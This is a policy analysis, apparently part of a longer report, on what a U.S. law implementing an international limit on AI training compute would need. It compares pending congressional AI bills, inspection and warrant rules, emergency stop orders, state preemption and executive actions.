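An AI implementing act based on the 1998 Act, with the changes that AI requires, would have nine parts:

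1. Link to the agreement: Congress names the agreement, relies on the commerce power as well as the treaty power, and says which duties end if the United States withdraws.
2. Prohibited conduct: nobody may knowingly train a model above the agreed limit or run a large undeclared cluster. The ban covers individuals, non-commercial work and conduct within a single state.
3. Responsible agency: one named office deals with the companies and the international body, and has a deadline for writing its regulations. It should not also promote the AI industry.
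4. Declarations: companies report their chips, data centers and planned training runs, and keep records in a form that is hard to alter.
5. Access: American officials lead every visit. Foreign inspectors observe, ask questions and report, but give no orders.
6. Warrants: officials need an administrative warrant for a site that a neutral rule selects, and a criminal search warrant when an accusation singles out an undeclared site. They get the warrant before they notify the company, and can skip it in an emergency.
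7. Secrecy and compensation: model weights stay on the site, officials who leak secrets face prison, and the government pays for losses that inspectors cause.
8. Penalties: fines are large enough to matter to a company that spends $1 million a day on computing. Knowing violations can bring prison, and officials can shut down a cluster.
9. Power to refuse: the President may keep inspectors out of military and intelligence sites only, and must offer other evidence of compliance.

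The withdrawal clause matters more for AI than it did for chemicals, because a ban on nerve agents is worth keeping whatever other countries do. A limit on AI training makes sense mainly if rivals accept it too, so if an AI agreement collapsed, Congress would probably want to drop the limit but keep the declarations.

### What the 2025 draft agreement would require

Implementing the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require all of this and several powers that have no model in the 1998 Act. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, so Congress would have to create a licensing system as well as a criminal ban. Under the draft, authorities of the international coalition would approve each run. If a foreign official also issued the license, Yoo's objection to outsiders exercising federal power would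 apply again, so an American office should issue it once the coalition has agreed.

The draft also bans keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule could affect universities and small companies as well as frontier developers. At the efficiency assumed in earlier examples, 16 of them would pass 10²² operations in 18 days but take about five years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore carry out a run that needed approval but would struggle to complete a banned one.

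Congress would have to make owners of larger clusters move their chips or admit monitors. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access at first, which raises a question about property rights. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken growers' property by letting union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court distinguished ordinary government inspections and said a government could make access a condition of a permit. Permanent monitors look more like the organizers than visiting chemical inspectors do.

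The safest course would be to make access a condition of the license to run a large cluster, and to set aside money in case a court still ordered compensation. But Congress could not then copy section 6712 of the chemical law in full, because that section bars such conditions.

Governments would also have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues propose using intelligence agencies, domestic police, compulsory reports, supply-chain records and whistleblowers. Congress can require sellers and data centers to report, but under *Printz v. United States* (1997) it cannot order state police to help with the search. Sellers' records may also be misleading. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in December 2026 at which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a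 company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it.

The ban on research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify would be the hardest part to enact. Besides raising the free speech problem, the ban would rely partly on inspectors interviewing researchers. If the research is a crime, a researcher can refuse to answer under the Fifth Amendment unless prosecutors grant immunity. Punishing the company with civil fines instead would make it easier to get answers from its staff. Congress would also have to protect employees who report forbidden work, since they may be the only people outside management who know about it.

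### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have no international agreement to implement, so they have written their AI bills for domestic reasons. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would block state laws about AI development, a provision that had already brought Trahan significant pushback, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept such a block, and that Trahan cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as a reason to support the bill.

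On 23 July, seven weeks later, the two introduced the draft's core rules on frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The July bill left out the draft's budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The draft would give CAISI $100 million a year, up from $15 million, and let it pay technical experts above the usual government scale, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

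Other proposals followed. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and to override state AI laws. Anthropic's draft became public in October. In the first week of December, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte's name is so far not on the revised version.

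The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their duties grow with their size:

- Every covered developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check each year that it follows it.
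- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed private evaluator, who judges whether the framework is good enough and reports at least every six months.

The table compares the bills. A dash marks a point that the published summaries of a bill leave out.

| | FRONTIER (July) | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE | Anthropic's draft |
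|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Under Secretary of Commerce | New Commerce regulator | New Commerce regulator | New Commerce regulator, with powers for CAISI | Commerce |
| Who tests | Licensed private evaluators | Independent evaluators | Independent evaluators | Government evaluators | Registered private evaluators |
| Right of entry | Evaluators get records, staff and systems | — | — | Evaluators work inside the company | — |
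| Power to block | Emergency orders | Yes | No release without approval | Yes, including emergency orders | Only by proving imminent risk to a court |
| Confidentiality | Redacted reports, exempt from public records law | — | — | — | — |
| Penalties | $1 million a day. For defying an order, $10 million a day and up to ten years in prison | — | — | Civil penalties, and liability for harm to third parties | — |
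| Start | Emergency orders at once, most duties after a year | — | — | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months | — |

The July FRONTIER bill has no provision for foreign inspectors or for declarations to an international body. Officials could not build a declaration from its registration form, because the form covers a company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but not its chips, data centers or planned training runs. The bill's evaluators would judge whether a company's precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, but an inspector enforcing a compute limit needs to know how many operations the company used.

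Hashim and colleagues mention no international provisions in the other bills, though their comparison is short. The June draft did address international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but shared standards alone would not give inspectors access to a company's buildings.

SAFE comes closest to what an agreement would need. It would let CAISI hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is an obvious input, so the government might be able to enforce an international limit on it without another statute. But the Supreme Court requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic importance, and a developer would argue that Congress had only domestic safety in mind. Adding a sentence to the bill that allows CAISI to set limits "to carry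 out an international agreement" would weaken that argument considerably.

MONITOR would require approval before a model is released, but an agreement that limits training needs a control that applies earlier. Senator Schiff had argued in September for placing independent monitors inside every AI company. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he credited others with suggesting the idea and said that a law was needed to make it compulsory. An implementing act could assign such monitors to check training runs.

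The private evaluators raise a separate warrant problem. Under the July bill, a company that denies its evaluator access risks a fine of up to $1 million a day. Like the Los Angeles hotel rule that the Supreme Court struck down, the bill provides no express way to contest a demand in court before the fines begin. A company's contract with its evaluator might count as consent, but the law would have forced the company to sign it.

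Bills that haven't been enacted lapse at the end of a Congress, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills, which gives them a chance to add international provisions.

### Changing a definition without changing the statute

An AI act should not write its numerical thresholds into the statute, as the 1998 Act did with its percentages for mixtures, because AI thresholds would become outdated much faster.

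The July FRONTIER bill lets the Under Secretary change the 10²⁶ compute threshold by regulation, but only to raise it. This is odd, because the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider better training methods, which are a reason to lower the threshold. The Under Secretary must review the threshold at least every two years. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling about sixfold a year, it will fall about 36-fold in two years.

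The threshold would cause problems immediately, because the emergency power covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less, so the Commerce Secretary could not suspend them, however dangerous they turned out to be.

The restriction protects small developers from an agency that wants to regulate everyone. But the bill's spending tests already exempt them from its heaviest duties, so Congress could let the agency raise or lower the compute threshold without burdening them much.

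Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the parties could change the thresholds after it took effect, and the United States would have to follow. The simplest law, defining the limit as whatever the agreement's council decides, would be risky. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as binding American law. It reasoned partly that doing so would raise serious doubts about handing lawmaking to an international body.

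American drug law offers a better method. If certain treaties require the United States to control a drug, the Controlled Substances Act directs the Attorney General to put it on one of the American schedules without making the usual findings. An American official therefore issues the order, although an international decision triggers the duty to do so. An AI act could likewise give the Commerce Secretary 30 days to match any new limit that the United States had accepted. Courts allow Congress to delegate such decisions if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them, and the Supreme Court applied that test generously in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Criminal penalties should start only after the new limit has been published and developers have had enough time to comply.

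A limit stated in H100s will mean little once companies stop buying them, so the agency would also need to publish a list that converts each new chip into H100 equivalents.

### Models that never leave the company

A frontier developer can use a model to write code and run experiments long before it sells access. European and Chinese rules mostly do not cover models at this stage. Chemical law does cover internal use. A plant that makes thiodiglycol and consumes all of it on site must still declare it if the amounts exceed the threshold.

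The July FRONTIER bill covers internal use. Large developers would normally send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks every three months, and the Secretary could suspend a model that only the company's own staff were using. But a company could use a new model for almost three months before the next summary was due, which is a long time if the model is helping to design its successor. SAFE deals with this better, because government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally.

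The July bill defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A developer could argue that a model still in training is neither, so the Secretary's power to suspend does not apply. A court would probably reject this argument, since the bill expressly lets the Secretary stop a model's development. An AI act can avoid the dispute by regulating the training run instead of the finished model.

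If the act regulates training runs, a company that exceeds a compute limit breaks the law before it has a model to release or use internally. The act would therefore need separate rules for internal use only if the agreement also limited what companies may do with models they already have, such as using them to automate AI research.

### How fast an order must take effect

An AI implementing act has to let the government stop a developer before a full hearing. A chemical plant that breaks the rules needs time to make a dangerous quantity of a chemical, but an AI model that has escaped its developer's control could do harm within hours, and a company could copy a model's weights abroad in less than an hour.

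Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The timetable then runs as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, without warning if the danger is too close to allow one.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing.
3. The Secretary has 30 days from that request to hold the hearing and decide.
4. The provisional order lapses 7 days after the decision, or 45 days after it began, whichever comes first.
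5. Before it lapses, the Secretary may issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed if the danger remains.

If the developer waits until day 10 to ask and the Secretary decides on day 40, the Commerce Department then has five days to issue the final order. If it misses that deadline, the restriction ends and a dangerous model could return to use. The Secretary cannot issue another provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

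The bill is also harsh on developers because no court may review the provisional order until there is a final one, except to decide whether the law itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. Courts let officials act first in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a power to close dangerous mines at once, but mine operators could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. A similar deadline in an AI act would make the power easier to defend and put little burden on the government.

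Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to court before blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. FRONTIER uses the same two figures, so the bills differ less on how severe the danger must be than on whom the government must convince and when. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports safety advocates' complaint that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. A judge can act within hours, so requiring a court order need not make the power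 unworkable, but proving an imminent disaster that quickly would be much harder than getting a hearing.

Neither bill's power suits an international agreement. If a rival government reported a training run of twice the agreed size, the Commerce Department could stop it only after finding that the run itself threatened mass casualties or enormous damage, and such a run often would not. An AI act needs a separate power to stop a run based on the violation alone. Officials would then have to show only that the run had passed the limit or that nobody had declared it, which is quicker to prove and easier for a court to check.

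If FRONTIER passed first, a stop order under an AI implementing act would have to fit alongside it. The July bill makes its emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could create an exception only by naming that section. A developer facing a stop order could therefore argue that it was really issued because of such a risk and was barred. Congress could prevent that defense by including one cross-reference to the section in the AI act.

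The July bill's orders bind anyone who knows about them and helps the developer disobey, a feature worth copying. Officials could so notify the cloud provider as well as the developer, and the provider could cut off access to the chips within minutes even if the developer did nothing. The orders also cover both copies the developer has modified and new models trained largely on a suspended model's output, but they cannot recall weights the developer has already published.

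### State laws

The June draft would have exempted companies from state rules on AI development for three years. The July bill is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in four areas: transparency, safety frameworks, incident reporting and auditing. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering the first three, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, names those states' laws as the target.

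Sponsors have since changed their approach to state laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three current bills would override stronger ones. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

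A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, also suits most of an AI implementing act. If California limited training runs to half the size that an international agreement allowed, no other country would have reason to complain. Duplicate reports would be a nuisance for companies, but the federal agency could reduce the duplication by sharing its forms with the states.

A state law that kept foreign nationals out of data centers, or made every inspection report public, could put the United States in breach of an AI agreement. Federal law would probably override such a law anyway. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business with Burma, because it interfered with the sanctions policy that Congress had given the President to run. The act should still say explicitly that it overrides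 such state laws, to avoid a lawsuit in the middle of an inspection.

Confidentiality is another reason to limit the states' role. The July FRONTIER bill lets state attorneys general sign up to receive incident reports and evaluators' assessments, and to sue companies over violations. This could help if federal officials were reluctant to enforce the law against a national champion, but it would also put sensitive files in up to 50 more offices. An AI act could let states sue over violations that have become public while allowing only federal agencies to hold inspection reports and foreign intelligence.

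### What the White House already does

The executive branch has already acted without Congress. Days before the June draft appeared, President Donald Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call. The system seems to have become much stricter by December. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR, which would forbid release without approval, would in effect formalize what the administration already does. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

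These steps could help an agreement indirectly. Auditors who start work in January would learn to examine a frontier developer without leaking its secrets, and some might later become the evaluators the bills require. Companies would also get used to having outsiders on their premises.

An informal system is still a weak basis for a promise to other governments. An executive order cannot by itself create a crime or a fine for a private company. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A President can pressure a company in other ways, such as through its government contracts, but a company that does little business with the government can resist.

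A later President can also cancel an arrangement that rests on an executive order. In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to order developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. An inspection agreement that depended on such an order could fail as quickly, without a vote in Congress and before other governments had time to respond.

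The July FRONTIER bill would also restrict the present system. Its emergency power would replace any other federal action with "the purpose or effect" of limiting a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials told a company to delay a release for that reason without issuing a formal order, the company could go to court. This would give companies a fairer process but leave officials with less flexibility than they have now.

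### Powers first, or an agreement first?

The best argument for waiting is that a country which restricts its own companies first has less to offer in negotiations. A rival that expected Congress to act anyway would have little reason to accept limits of its own in return. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

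Waiting would also keep Congress from committing to the wrong rules, a mistake it made with chemical mixtures. If Congress defined training compute or covered developers in its own way now, negotiators might have to accept a worse agreement or ask Congress to rewrite the law.

The argument for acting first is that delay would do more harm with AI than it did with chemical weapons. The three-year delay in opening American chemical plants to inspectors embarrassed the government but probably did not make anyone much less safe. If AI training methods improved sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 216 over the same period. An agreement that limited training runs to 10²⁵ operations could be nearly useless by the time officials had the power to enforce it.

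Even passing the law on the day the treaty was signed would be too late, because most of SAFE's duties would start 18 months after it passed, and most of July FRONTIER's after a year. Officials would also need time to license evaluators, hire inspectors and test their methods. American negotiators would bargain better if they already knew how many chips the United States had and which checks worked, much as the chemical weapons negotiators learned from trial inspections.

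Both arguments are good, but they apply to different powers. Congress should now require declarations and record-keeping, authorize inspections by American officials, and create a power to stop dangerous models. These measures would be useful even if no agreement followed, and adopting them would give up little in a negotiation. A limit on the size of training runs is the concession worth trading, so it should wait for other countries.

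Congress could still write the limit in advance and have it take effect only after a specified event. It has passed laws of this kind for more than two centuries. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld one that told the President to put tariffs on sugar, coffee and other goods from any country he found to be treating American exports unfairly. An AI act could provide that a compute limit takes effect 30 days after the President certifies that an agreement is in force and that China and the other main parties have made the same limit binding on their own developers.

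Such a clause would strengthen the American offer, because other governments would know that the limit did not depend on another vote in Congress. Its weak point is the certificate, since China might pass a law and not enforce it. The President should therefore have to consider inspection results as well as the text of foreign laws. Congress should also write that the President "shall" certify once the conditions are met, because "may" would let a President who disliked the agreement leave American developers unrestricted after every other party had kept its promise.
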